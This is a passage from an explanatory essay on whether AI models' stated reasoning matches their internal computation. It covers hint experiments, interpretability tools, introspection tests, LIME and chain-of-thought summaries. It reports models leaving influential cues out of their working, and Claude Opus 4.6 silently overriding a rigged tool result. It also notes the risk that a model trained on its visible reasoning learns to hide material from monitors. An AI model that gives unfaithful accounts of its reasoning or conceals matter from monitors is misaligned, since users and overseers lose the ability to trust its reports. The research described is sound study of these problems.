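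Bürger and colleagues show that the working can leave out an important detail even when the model needs the working to get the right answer. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, details of patients and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without working. Then they deleted one detail, such as the patient's sex, and measured how much less often the model got the diagnosis right over many attempts.

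This gives a minimum for how often the detail mattered. If the model got 50 of 100 questions right with the patient's sex and 40 without it, at least 10 of the 50 right answers, or 20%, would depend on that detail. The actual minimum was 19% for sex and 24% for a field in the records called "query on thyroxine", yet the written working almost never used either detail.

The patient's sex must have influenced the diagnosis mostly while the model was writing its working, rather than in the final pass. Bürger and colleagues tested this by withholding the patient's sex until the model had written its working and the answer had settled. Revealing it at that point had only about 7% of the full effect.

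A diagnosis can legitimately take the patient's sex into account, and written working that omits it is incomplete, though not necessarily false. But a patient who read the working couldn't tell that her sex had affected the diagnosis. The omission also doesn't mean that the model had decided on the diagnosis beforehand, because the diagnosis did depend on the working she read.

Bürger and colleagues tested models with at most 31 billion weights, and larger ones may behave differently. The researchers expect the written working to reveal more when a model needs many consecutive passes to work out the influence, as it might with a hint in code. A patient's sex and a neighbour's answer of 5 need no working out.

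## Why can the computation not simply be read out and put into words?

Written working can leave out something that shaped the answer, but a developer can also look at the computation itself. She can run "3x + 5 = 20" through a model, save every activation, and repeat the run exactly. This gives her an enormous table of numbers, none of them labelled "subtract 5". In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Nobody designed the steps between the equation and the answer, x = 5, so the developer has no plan to compare the numbers with.

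### One number, many concepts

A model's activations are harder to read because a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, rather than to one concept such as "15" or "subtraction". The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activations across many neurons and letting the patterns overlap.

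Suppose a tiny model has only two numbers to store three concepts. It represents A as (1, 0), B as (−0.5, 0.87) and C as (−0.5, −0.87). To test for a concept, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that concept's pattern and adds the results. When the activations are (1, 0), this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, so a layer that ignores negative results detects only A. When A and B occur together, their patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87) and each scores about 0.5, which is weaker but still detectable. When all three occur, the patterns cancel out and the layer detects none of them. The method works as long as few concepts occur at once, and any one passage of text involves only a tiny share of the concepts a model stores.

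Someone who watched only the first of the two numbers would see it change for all three concepts, so they couldn't tell what it stood for. They would first have to find the pattern for each concept, and a real model has thousands of numbers per token at every layer.

Researchers then have to name the patterns. They usually train a second network to break the activations into features, then have a language model read the texts in which each feature is active and write a label for it. The label may not fit, and there may be no human word that does. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) cite two findings that give reason for caution. The labels score about as well when the second network is trained on a model with random weights, which has learned nothing. Also, two such networks trained on the same model with the same data find different features.

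Even if the features had good labels, the labels wouldn't give a step-by-step account of the computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two calculations that ran in parallel, but a sentence has to describe them one after the other. A list of every feature that contributed to the answer, 95, might be faithful, but it would not be readable.

### A diagram of a substitute

The attribution graph for 36 + 59 shows a substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku, not the model itself. In each layer of a transformer, *attention* brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of neurons then transforms the information at each token. Superposition makes the neurons hard to read, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a *transcoder* to replace them. It receives the same input as the neurons and learns to produce the same output, but it uses features to do so.

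To draw a graph for one prompt, the researchers go through these steps:

1. They run the prompt through the original model and record what happens.
2. They swap the neurons for the transcoder's features. The features reproduce the neurons' output only roughly, so the researchers add the missing difference back in as an "error" term.
3. They fix the attention to whatever it was in the original run. The substitute now gives exactly the original output for this prompt.
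4. With the attention fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a matter of multiplying and adding, so a computer can work out all of it.
5. They discard the weak connections, then group and name the features that remain.

Each shortcut leaves part of the computation unexplained. The error terms are parts of the computation that have no label. The method copies the model's attention without explaining it, so a graph can show that information about the 36 reached the end of the prompt, but not why the model attended to the 36. If that was the interesting step, the graph leaves it out. Because of these gaps, the researchers test a graph by changing features in the original model, as they did when they turned 1995 into 1998.

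The method gives a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of prompts, and it is also slow. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, understanding a graph takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words. Each graph explains a single output token, and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers.

### How far can the substitute stray?

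A substitute can fit the model well on ordinary text and badly on other text. Ladner and Althoff give the example of a request about cultivating a pathogen. At first, the most active features concern pathogens, and a safety auditor relying on them would refuse the request. After a small change of wording, the most active features concern workplace culture, and the auditor would allow it.

They tested how common this is in five families of small open models, including GPT-2, by comparing the 20 most active features before and after a change of wording. They scored the overlap by dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on either. In the worst case, a single synonym lowered the score to 0.27 in one layer of GPT-2, so only eight or nine of the 20 features remained in the top 20. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the lowest score was 0.05, or about two features.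 But in Gemma 2 2B, with the same type of substitute, the score after a single synonym averaged 0.78 across the layers, or 17 to 18 features.

A changed list isn't always the substitute's fault. A synonym can shift the meaning of a sentence, and the model may really process the new wording differently. One model changed its own prediction of the next token for 21% of the single-synonym swaps. To separate the two, Ladner and Althoff compared the substitute with the part of the model it replaces. They call the two δ-equivalent on a set H of activations if

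|original(h) − substitute(h)| ≤ δ for every h in H,

where the difference is the largest one in any single number of the output. Searching for bad cases shows that δ must be at least a certain size. A program called a verifier then proves that δ is no more than some larger size, for every point in the set, including the infinitely many that nobody has tried. The true worst case lies between the two.

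In GPT-2's later layers, both bounds rose so high that Ladner and Althoff doubt the features can still be meaningfully interpreted. Retraining one substitute with the worst case in mind cut the proven bound by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to survive a rewording.

The paper doesn't argue that reading a model is impossible, though its title suggests that. Its bounds hold one layer at a time, because verifiers can't yet handle a whole model, and its main results concern GPT-2, a model from 2019. The set H also includes blends of the activations from different wordings, which may not arise from any actual sentence. The paper does show that a substitute's good record on ordinary text is poor evidence of how it will do on unusual text. Attribution graphs partly avoid this problem because their error terms correct the substitute for each prompt.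 Ladner and Althoff reply that a new correction for every prompt doesn't describe the model's mechanism, which seems fair.

At least one leading team no longer makes full explanation its main goal. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Nanda's team at Google DeepMind moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to research that it can judge by results on test tasks. The team made this change because it thinks it can do more good with other work, and full explanation may still be possible.

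### Turning activations into sentences

Researchers can try to turn activations directly into text instead of drawing a diagram. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) applies one tool for this, the *natural language autoencoder*, to several Claude models. The tool consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activations for one token at one layer and writes a description of them. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the original activations. The process is a little like describing a drawing over the telephone to someone who has to redraw it.

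The researchers train the pair to make the redrawn numbers as close as possible to the originals. They score the result by

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (error of the reconstruction / error of always guessing the average activation),

using squared errors. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score doesn't reward a description for being true, or even for being in English. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a certain point in a text. This kept them readable, but the descriptions start from one model's guesses about another, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

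#### How the researchers check a description

Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. This suggests that the two models rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words, rather than on an invented code hidden in the choice or order of words.

Another check is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This might only show that adding the idea of a mouse makes a model write about mice. In a second experiment,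 a user asked for an odd number, but according to the system prompt, even numbers would earn a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. That is better evidence, but the behaviour was fragile and the researchers couldn't reproduce it with the public version of the model.

The researchers also compared descriptions with attribution graphs. In one test, a user gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a calculation tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool and had gone back to that answer. The graph supported this, since features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the question. A user who saw the tool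 call followed by the answer would have been wrong about where the answer came from.

The descriptions often contain mistakes. When the model read a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about its details, and claims repeated in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were right more often than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not reliably enough to show whether a single claim was true. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

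Those mistakes concern the text the model was reading, which anyone can check. Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?*, an outside test of the method, does not classify even an implausible description as false, because the description might still match the computation.

Researchers can still test such claims indirectly. The descriptions sometimes suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected it was taking a test when its written output gave no sign of this. Nobody can observe that suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more like ordinary requests, which should reduce it. In every case, signs of suspicion in the descriptions became rarer or stayed as common as before. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports another test, in which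 an automated auditor had to discover a motive that researchers had trained into a model. The auditor succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them.

The verbalizer is itself a language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that it could infer things that the activations don't contain. Given activations that represent 3x + 5 = 20 and the answer 5, it might write that the model subtracted 5 and divided by 3, simply because that is how people solve equations. Its description would then be no better than the model's own after-the-fact explanation.

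Even a perfect description would cover only what the activations represent at one point. It might show that a 15 was present, but not how the model got from the 15 to the 5. Because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each set of activations, the researchers also find it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### The words a model is ready to say

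In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic instead looked for the part of a model's activations that the model could put into words itself.

Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, relies on small nudges. If someone changes the activations at one layer slightly, the activations at the last layer change too, both for the current token and for later ones. The lens records the average size and direction of that effect:

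J = average of (change in last-layer activations / change in activations at this layer),

taken over many positions in a thousand texts. The model already has a step that turns last-layer activations into a score for every token. Combining that step with J gives each token a pattern at each earlier layer, which on average makes the model more likely to say that token, now or later. The averaging matters because it picks out a general readiness to say a word, not an effect peculiar to one sentence. Researchers can then compare the activations at any point with these patterns and list the words that match best.

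The *J-space* consists of the activations that can be made by combining a small number of these patterns, usually at most 25. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

#### Steps that appear in order

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. On 50 questions with a hidden step like this, swapping the patterns produced the answer that matched the new one 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

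The J-space has a large effect on the model's answers for its size. For a set of 90 questions, the researchers built a fuller representation of each hidden step and split it into parts inside and outside the J-space. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended on 61% of questions. Swapping the much larger outside part did so on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers stopped that swap from affecting the J-space.

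Opus 4.5 also answered the sum (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 without writing any working. The number 21 reached the top of the lens's list first, then 42 a few layers later, and finally the answer, 49. We don't have this kind of evidence for a child solving an equation, where we would look for the number 15.

It wouldn't be a complete account, though. The lens shows that the model passed through 21 but not how it added 4 and 17. The lens may also work poorly for numbers. In another experiment, the researchers swapped one concept for another, such as France for China, and checked whether answers about capitals, languages and so on changed to match. The answers did so in 76 of 192 trials, and least often for number words. Either the model handles small whole numbers outside the J-space, or the lens has the wrong patterns for them.

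#### What stays outside

Some tasks don't depend on the J-space. The researchers had Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. The model then said the language was French when asked, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Similarly, a model that breaks lines at a regular width has to track the length of each line. The count didn't appear in the J-space while the model was just writing, but it did when someone asked for it. Anthropic reports that Claude still interacted normally when it couldn't use its J-space, but lost its higher-order abilities.

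This may explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a mistaken account of how it added 36 and 59. If the model makes its rough estimate outside the J-space, the J-space may hold nothing about that estimate for it to report. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) compare the model with people in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists whose theory of the brain inspired the study, note that people can report mostly the slow mental steps they take one at a time, and often make up explanations for the rest. They think the J-space has a similar limit, but say the evidence is still thin. The idea would also fit the second graders who solved 18 + 7 − 7 in under 3 seconds but said they had added and subtracted.

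The lens covers only concepts that a single token can name, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* distinguishes the J-space from whatever space the model really uses, which the J-space is meant to approximate. Among outside attempts to repeat the work, Neel Nanda reproduced some of the findings on an open-weight model, but *J-Lens* reports a failed replication on GPT-2. GPT-2 is much smaller and older, so it may have no such space.

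Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, took readings with the lens at successive points in written working and trained a simple classifier to tell faithful from unfaithful examples. Its balanced accuracy averaged about 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. That was better than the other methods they tried, but on an even mix of faithful and unfaithful working the classifier would be wrong about a quarter of the time, which is too often for a lay user judging a single answer.

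### Training a model to explain itself

If outside tools are slow or unreliable, perhaps a model can learn to give the account itself. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested this on three tasks where other methods had already supplied an answer to learn from:

- **Describing a feature.** The model receives the pattern for one of its features and has to say what kind of text activates it, for example "city names".
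- **Predicting the effect of a change inside.** While the model processes "Paris is the capital of", the researchers replace some activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to say whether the answer will change, and to what.
- **Predicting the effect of a change in the question.** A multiple-choice question comes with a hint such as "Hint: B". The explainer has to say whether the answer would change without it, and to what.

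Each task compared a copy of the original model that was trained to explain it, a different model with the same training, and a model without that training. The scores below are out of 100. For features, another language model judged how close the description was to the existing label. For the other tasks, the score is the percentage of predictions that were exactly right.

| Task | Trained copy of the same model | Trained different model | Untrained |
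|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a feature | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Effect of a change inside | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Effect of removing a hint | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

The last row matters most to a lay user. Before training, the model predicted on only 8.6% of questions that removing the hint would change its answer, although it would have done so on about half. After training, it could often have correctly told the user, "Without your hint I would have said C." Most models leave this out in the hint test, though the models in this experiment answered immediately, without written working.

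Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of the trained copy to privileged access, meaning that a model can draw on its own internals in a way that another model can't. Their results also allow a less interesting explanation. An earlier version of the model and a version trained to follow instructions described its features as well as the trained copy did, with scores of 77.0 and 77.1. Having similar activations may be what helps, because the patterns then mean much the same thing in both models. And to predict what the original would do without a hint, a copy can work out its own answer. A child can likewise predict her answer to a new equation by solving it, without any insight into how she solved the last one.

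These tasks also fall short of an explanation, because the trained copy learned to answer set questions in a set form, one kind at a time. Li and colleagues recommend always checking its reports with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

### Noticing a planted thought

A model might have some access to its own activations without any special training. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of activations for a concept, added it to a model's activations in an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best-performing models, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when he used the injection layer and strength that worked best.

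The experiment has an advantage over asking a model how it reached an answer, because the researcher knows which concept was inserted into the activations. The concept appears nowhere in the conversation, so the model can't infer it from there. But a success rate of 20% under the best conditions is low, and a concept inserted from outside may be easier to notice than an ordinary step in a calculation.

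Gurnee and colleagues later ran a version of this test on newer models, which reported the injected concept in most trials. Part of the improvement may come from an easier task, because the researchers started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, so it only had to name one. When they injected nothing, its most likely reply was "elephant", so the fact that it names a thought is not evidence that one was injected.

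The more useful finding is that injecting the J-space part of a concept produced a report nearly as often as injecting the lens's own pattern for it. Injecting the rest of the concept produced few reports, even at several times the strength. So the model can report some of what is in its activations, and the lens helps to show which part. The experiment doesn't show that the model uses that part when a user asks, "How did you get that?"

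### What would show that an explanation draws on the process?

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard of evidence for this question. Its test case is a multiple-choice question preceded by a sentence that endorses a wrong answer, such as "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (C)". In the three main models, this cue raised the rate of choosing the wrong option by 64 to 68 percentage points, so it clearly caused many of the answers. When the models had to explain their choice, they seldom mentioned the expert, and the highest rate for any model was 6.4%.

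The model might leave the expert out of its explanation for two reasons. It may not use its record of the cue when it explains itself, or it may use that record without mentioning it, as a child might look back at her neighbour's sheet to decide which textbook steps to recite. Reading more explanations can't show which of these is happening.

Looking inside isn't enough either, unless the researcher rules out some duller possibilities. Eftekharizadeh pairs each common kind of evidence with a control:

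| What researchers find | What else could explain it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the cue's effect on the explanation | They may matter for any text the model writes | Try other components that are just as important in general |
| Copying activations from the answer into the explanation changes it | Any foreign activations might do the same | Copy activations from a run where the expert named another option |
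| A pattern in the activations reveals which option the expert named | The information may be there but unused | Edit the activations with a pattern fitted in the same way to scrambled labels |

Copying activations from the answer moved the prediction for the explanation's next word by 0.194. In the control, copying them from a run with a different cue moved it by 0.189, so almost none of the effect depended on what the expert had said. Patterns in the activations revealed the named option almost perfectly in all three main models. But in the model where editing along this pattern had the largest effect, a pattern fitted to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76% of the same effect. Eftekharizadeh had decided in advance that the scrambled pattern must produce less than half.

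A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the standard on one measure, but the real and scrambled edits on that measure differed in size. Changing the option that the expert named also changed whether the expert agreed with the model's answer, so the model may have been responding to the agreement. Eftekharizadeh concludes that a link between the explanation and the cue is "not established". This does not rule out a link, because the models were small, with at most eight billion weights, and the link could run through an untested part of the computation.

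Convincing evidence would require a researcher to know something that caused the answer, and to change the model's internal record of that cause while keeping the answer fixed. The explanation would then have to change to match, and by clearly more than it does after an edit of the same size that is unrelated to the cause. The injected-thought experiments have good controls, but the planted concept didn't cause an answer that the model then had to explain. Li and colleagues' trained models predict what causes an answer, but nobody has changed the internal record of a cause to see whether their reports change to match.

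For 36 + 59, a researcher would have to make the model reach 95 by a different method and then ask how it got there. For example, the model could recall the answer instead of combining an estimate with a last digit. If it described carrying the 1 in both cases, its explanation would not be based on the method it had used.

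## What is lost when an account is made simple enough for a lay user?

Even if researchers establish how a model got 95 from 36 + 59, someone still has to explain it to the user, who won't read a diagram of features and arrows. A shorter account has to leave things out, and one way to see what is lost is to compare what readers of each version could predict about the model.

### Four accounts of one sum

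Claude 3.5 Haiku combined a rough estimate of the total with an exact last digit. Someone could describe this in at least four ways:

| Account | Is it faithful? | What a reader can predict from it |
|---|---|---|
| Every activation from the run | Yes, and complete | Nothing, without a computer and the model's weights |
| The researchers' attribution graph | Largely, but incomplete | How the answer should change if someone alters a feature |
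| "It estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately" | Yes, but very incomplete | What kinds of mistake to expect |
| "It added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens" | Mostly not | The right answer, but not how the model might go wrong |

The activations are a complete record, but a person couldn't learn anything from reading them. A computer that also had the weights could compute the model's answer to 47 + 38, but only by running the model again.

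A trained reader can do more with the graph. She can predict that replacing "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9" will change the last digit to 8 and leave the size of the answer alone. Her predictions about a different sum are less reliable, because each graph covers a single prompt.

The plain sentence is short enough for anyone to follow, and a user can still predict some errors from it. If the last digit is right but the estimate is poor, the model should miss by ten. An estimate of 89 would lead to 85, the nearest number ending in 5, and an estimate of 101 would lead to 105. If the estimate is good but the last digit is wrong, the answer should be something like 94. But a user can't tell from the sentence how often either error happens, or with which sums.

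The carrying account can also explain an error of ten, since a child who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85 instead of 95. A user who saw the model answer 85 might therefore take it as proof that the model carries. To tell the two accounts apart, she would need a sum with no carrying, such as 32 + 51. An answer of 73 instead of 83 could come from a poor estimate but not from a forgotten carry.

A user can follow the carrying story with a pencil and confirm that 95 is right, which the true sentence doesn't help her do. The story is a good justification, and for a sum that may be all she needs. But if she also takes it as a description of how the model works, she will expect the wrong things of the model.

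### Why the false account is the easiest to accept

A lay user can't check an account against the model's activations, only against what she already knows. The carrying story matches the method she learned at school, and its steps are correct and lead to the right answer. The true account, in which the model estimates the total, is harder to believe. She may not see why a computer would estimate anything, or how it could know that the total is near 92 before adding the numbers. She might reasonably suspect that whoever told her this had misunderstood.

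Research on other kinds of explanation suggests the same thing. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo found that people prefer explanations that are simple, general and consistent with what they already believe. They sometimes chose an explanation with one cause over an explanation with two, even when the two causes together were more probable. Derek Koehler, also a psychologist, found that merely giving people an explanation for a claim makes them think the claim is more likely to be true. The effect is stronger when the explanation resembles those they have seen for earlier facts, and most people have seen teachers use carrying to explain two-digit sums. None of these experiments used a model's account of a sum, but it would be surprising if lay users preferred the true account to one about carrying.

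The story about carrying the 1 is no shorter than the true sentence. Someone who starts with the graph and keeps leaving out details will end up with something like the true sentence, but never with the carried 1, which was not in the graph.

### A simple model standing in for a complicated one

Often there is no diagram to shorten. A bank may score loan applicants with a model that its own staff can't describe, or buy the scores from a company that keeps its method secret. One common response is to build a second, much simpler model that imitates the first one near a single case, and to show the applicant that. The best-known method is LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016. It has four steps:

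1. Make many slightly altered copies of the case.
2. Run the copies through the original model and record its outputs.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the original case.
4. Fit a simple formula to the results, usually a weighted sum, and show the user the weights.

Suppose the bank's hidden model multiplies two numbers, so that the score is a × b. An applicant with a = 2 and b = 3 scores 6. Four altered copies, each with a and b moved up or down by 1, give these results:

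| a | b | True score | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 11 |

The four copies are equally close to the applicant, so they count equally. Moving a from 1 to 3 raises the average true score from 3 to 9, which is 3 points per unit. Moving b from 2 to 4 raises it from 4 to 8, which is 2 points per unit. The best-fitting formula is therefore

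score ≈ 6 + 3(a − 2) + 2(b − 3),

and the applicant reads "3 points per unit of a, 2 per unit of b".

This formula works well for small changes. At a = 3 and b = 4, it predicts 11 and the true score is 12, but at a = 6 and b = 8, it predicts 28 and the true score is 48. The formula always falls short by (a − 2)(b − 3), which is 1 in the first case and 20 in the second.

That expression is zero when only one of the two numbers changes, so an applicant who raises a and leaves b at 3 gains 3 points per unit, however much she raises a. A product is unusual in this respect. In most real models, even a single input has a bigger effect at some values than at others.

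The simple account leaves out that a and b each affect how much the other counts. It implies that a is worth more than b, which is true for this applicant but not for everyone. An applicant with a = 5 and b = 2 gains 2 points per unit of a and 5 per unit of b, and one with b = 0 gains nothing from a. If these three people compared their explanations, they might conclude that the bank was judging them by different rules, even though it used the same rule for all three.

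The account also doesn't show how the model reached its answer, because LIME uses only the model's inputs and outputs. A program could get 6 from 2 and 3 by multiplying, by adding 3 twice or by looking the answer up in a table, and LIME would produce the same formula in each case. The attribution graph also relies on a substitute for the model, but researchers fit that substitute to the model's inner layers and can test it there.

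Someone also has to choose which inputs to include in the explanation. For pictures, Ribeiro and colleagues changed whole regions, because a single pixel means nothing to a reader. A separate program had divided the picture into regions without regard to how the model processed it. If the model had relied on a texture spread across the whole picture, the explanation would still have had to be in terms of regions.

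### The case for leaving things out

Tim Miller's survey of social science research on explanation contains the best-known defence of short explanations. Miller argues that explanations are *contrastive*. People usually want to know why an event happened instead of something else they had in mind, rather than everything that led to it, so a good answer mentions only what made that difference. In his example, someone asks a program why it labelled a picture "spider" and not "beetle". The program should answer that the creature has eight legs and a beetle has six. It needs to mention the number of eyes only if someone asks about an animal with eight legs that isn't a spider.

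Explaining why a model gave one answer rather than another works well for 36 + 59. The model answered 95 and not 85 because it had estimated that the total was near 92. It answered 95 and not 94 because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Each explanation describes one of the model's two calculations and ignores the other, but both are faithful and at least as easy to follow as the story about carrying the 1.

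Miller also reports that people pick one or two causes from many and favour unusual ones. He describes explaining as a kind of conversation in which the speaker adapts to what the listener knows. On this view, a complete list of causes would be a bad explanation even if someone had time to read it. A short answer does less harm when the listener can ask another question, as the user who wondered about 85 could then ask about 94.

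The explainer has to guess which alternative the listener has in mind. A woman who asks why the bank refused her loan may mean "when you approved one last year" or "when you approved my colleague", and the same reason is unlikely to answer both. The explainer also has to know which causes made the difference. A doctor who gives one of ten reasons for a diagnosis knows the other nine, but a model that produces "because your income is low" may only be producing a likely sentence, whether or not income affected the decision. Miller's findings describe what people look for in an explanation, and the carrying story would meet most of those criteria.

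Some philosophers go further and defend accounts that are partly false. In a 2022 paper, *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Will Fleisher considers the objection that methods like LIME merely rationalise, since the simple model they produce works quite differently from the one it is supposed to explain. He replies that scientific models also differ from what they explain. The ideal gas law assumes that molecules take up no space and don't attract each other. Both assumptions are false, but the law still helps people understand why squeezing a gas raises its pressure. Fleisher argues that a simplified model can likewise give real understanding of an AI system.

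The comparison with the gas law is fair to the formula for a × b, within limits. Physicists know that the gas law fails when a gas is close to turning into a liquid, and they can measure the pressure to see how far off the law is. An applicant who reads "3 points per unit of a, 2 per unit of b" isn't told when the formula fails and has no way to measure its error. Adding "for small changes only" would make the account a few words longer and much less misleading.

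Fleisher's defence wouldn't justify the carrying story. The gas law leaves out forces that hardly matter in an ordinary room but keeps the moving molecules that cause the pressure, whereas the carrying story omits the estimate that puts the answer in the nineties and describes a carry instead.

### The case against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that people should avoid stand-ins altogether when a decision is important. If a simple model matched the original in every case, nobody would need the original. So the simple model must be wrong somewhere. Even if its explanations are right for 90% of applicants, an applicant can't tell whether hers is one of the wrong ones.

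Rudin adds that a stand-in can match the original's outputs while relying on different factors. Suppose the people in a bank's records who have high incomes are the same people who own homes. A stand-in that uses only home ownership could then reproduce every decision of a model that uses only income. An applicant refused for her low income would be told that she was refused because she rents, and buying a house wouldn't change the model's decision.

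Rudin's alternative is to build models that people can read as they are. US courts have used a commercial program called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will reoffend. She describes a model of three if-then rules, based on age, sex and number of previous offences, that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. A defendant could read the rules, see which applied to him, and object to them, for instance because one uses his sex.

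Rich Caruana and colleagues built a model that predicted a pneumonia patient's risk of dying by adding up separate contributions from her age, her other illnesses and so on. Doctors could inspect each contribution as a chart, and one chart showed that a history of asthma *lowered* the predicted risk. The pattern was in the data, probably because hospitals treat asthma patients with pneumonia quickly and aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, patients could have died. Because the contribution from asthma was separate, someone could set it to zero. Models of this type can also include contributions from pairs of factors, so one could have shown the bank's a × b without simplifying it.

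Readable models work best with a moderate number of factors that mean something to people. For text and images, where a model has to combine millions of details, they do much worse than neural networks. Nobody has built a chatbot whose workings people can read like a list of three rules. Rudin's argument is therefore a good reason not to score loan applicants with a language model, but it doesn't help someone who has already asked one a question.

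### What users of current products see

Chatbot users see another kind of simplification. Many products show text about how the model worked on a question, but this is often a summary of the model's chain of thought rather than the original text.

In September 2024, OpenAI chose to show users a summary of the chain of thought of o1, its first reasoning model, instead of the full text. The Social Science Research Council's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) gives two motives. OpenAI wanted to stop competitors from training cheaper models on the full text, and it wanted to keep the chain of thought useful for monitoring. The full text may contain material that OpenAI doesn't want to publish, so showing it to users would require training the model to keep that material out. The model might then learn to leave out what the company's monitors needed to see.

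The Chinese company DeepSeek instead showed users all of R1's reasoning. This was popular, and it put pressure on American companies to reveal more. But by May 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all showed users what appeared to be summaries, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026).

When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, it announced that a smaller model would condense long chains of thought. It said that only about 5% were long enough to need this, so a user might have seen the original text for one question and a summary for the next. In June 2025 the Social Science Research Council praised Anthropic for showing the full chain of thought, which was true of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not always of Claude 4.

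#### How well do the summaries match?

Very little is known outside the companies about how well their summaries match a model's full chain of thought. In 2025 the Social Science Research Council noted that no tools existed for checking one against the other, and an outsider who has only the summary can't make the comparison. Researchers can write their own summaries, as Palod and colleagues did by having GPT-4o-mini summarise R1's working, but that doesn't show how accurate the companies' summaries are.

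Suppose a model solves 3x + 5 = 20 by trying x = 4, which gives 17, and then x = 5, which gives 20. "Tested values until one worked" would be a good summary. "Solved the equation" would be true but would leave out the method. "Isolated x and found 5" would be false, and it is probably the phrase that appears most often beside such equations in the summarising model's training data.

Even a perfect summary omits whatever the chain of thought leaves out. Only 25% of the hints that changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers appeared in its chain of thought. If a summary kept 60% of those mentions, a user would see about 15% of the hints. The 60% is hypothetical because no company has published the real figure, but mentions do seem easy to lose when text is shortened. In Young's study, final answers acknowledged the hint far less often than the chains of thought did.

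A user who reads a summary is therefore two steps from the model's computation. The chain of thought may misdescribe the computation, and the summary may misdescribe the chain of thought. If the summary doesn't mention her suggestion, she can't tell whether the summary omitted it, the chain of thought omitted it, or it had no effect.

#### Useful working may be hard to read

Showing everyone the full text wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because working that helps a model isn't always working that a person can follow. Siddhant Bhambri, Upasana Biswas and Subbarao Kambhampati tested this in 2025 in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* They trained small Llama and Qwen models to answer questions about supplied texts, using four kinds of written working as training material:

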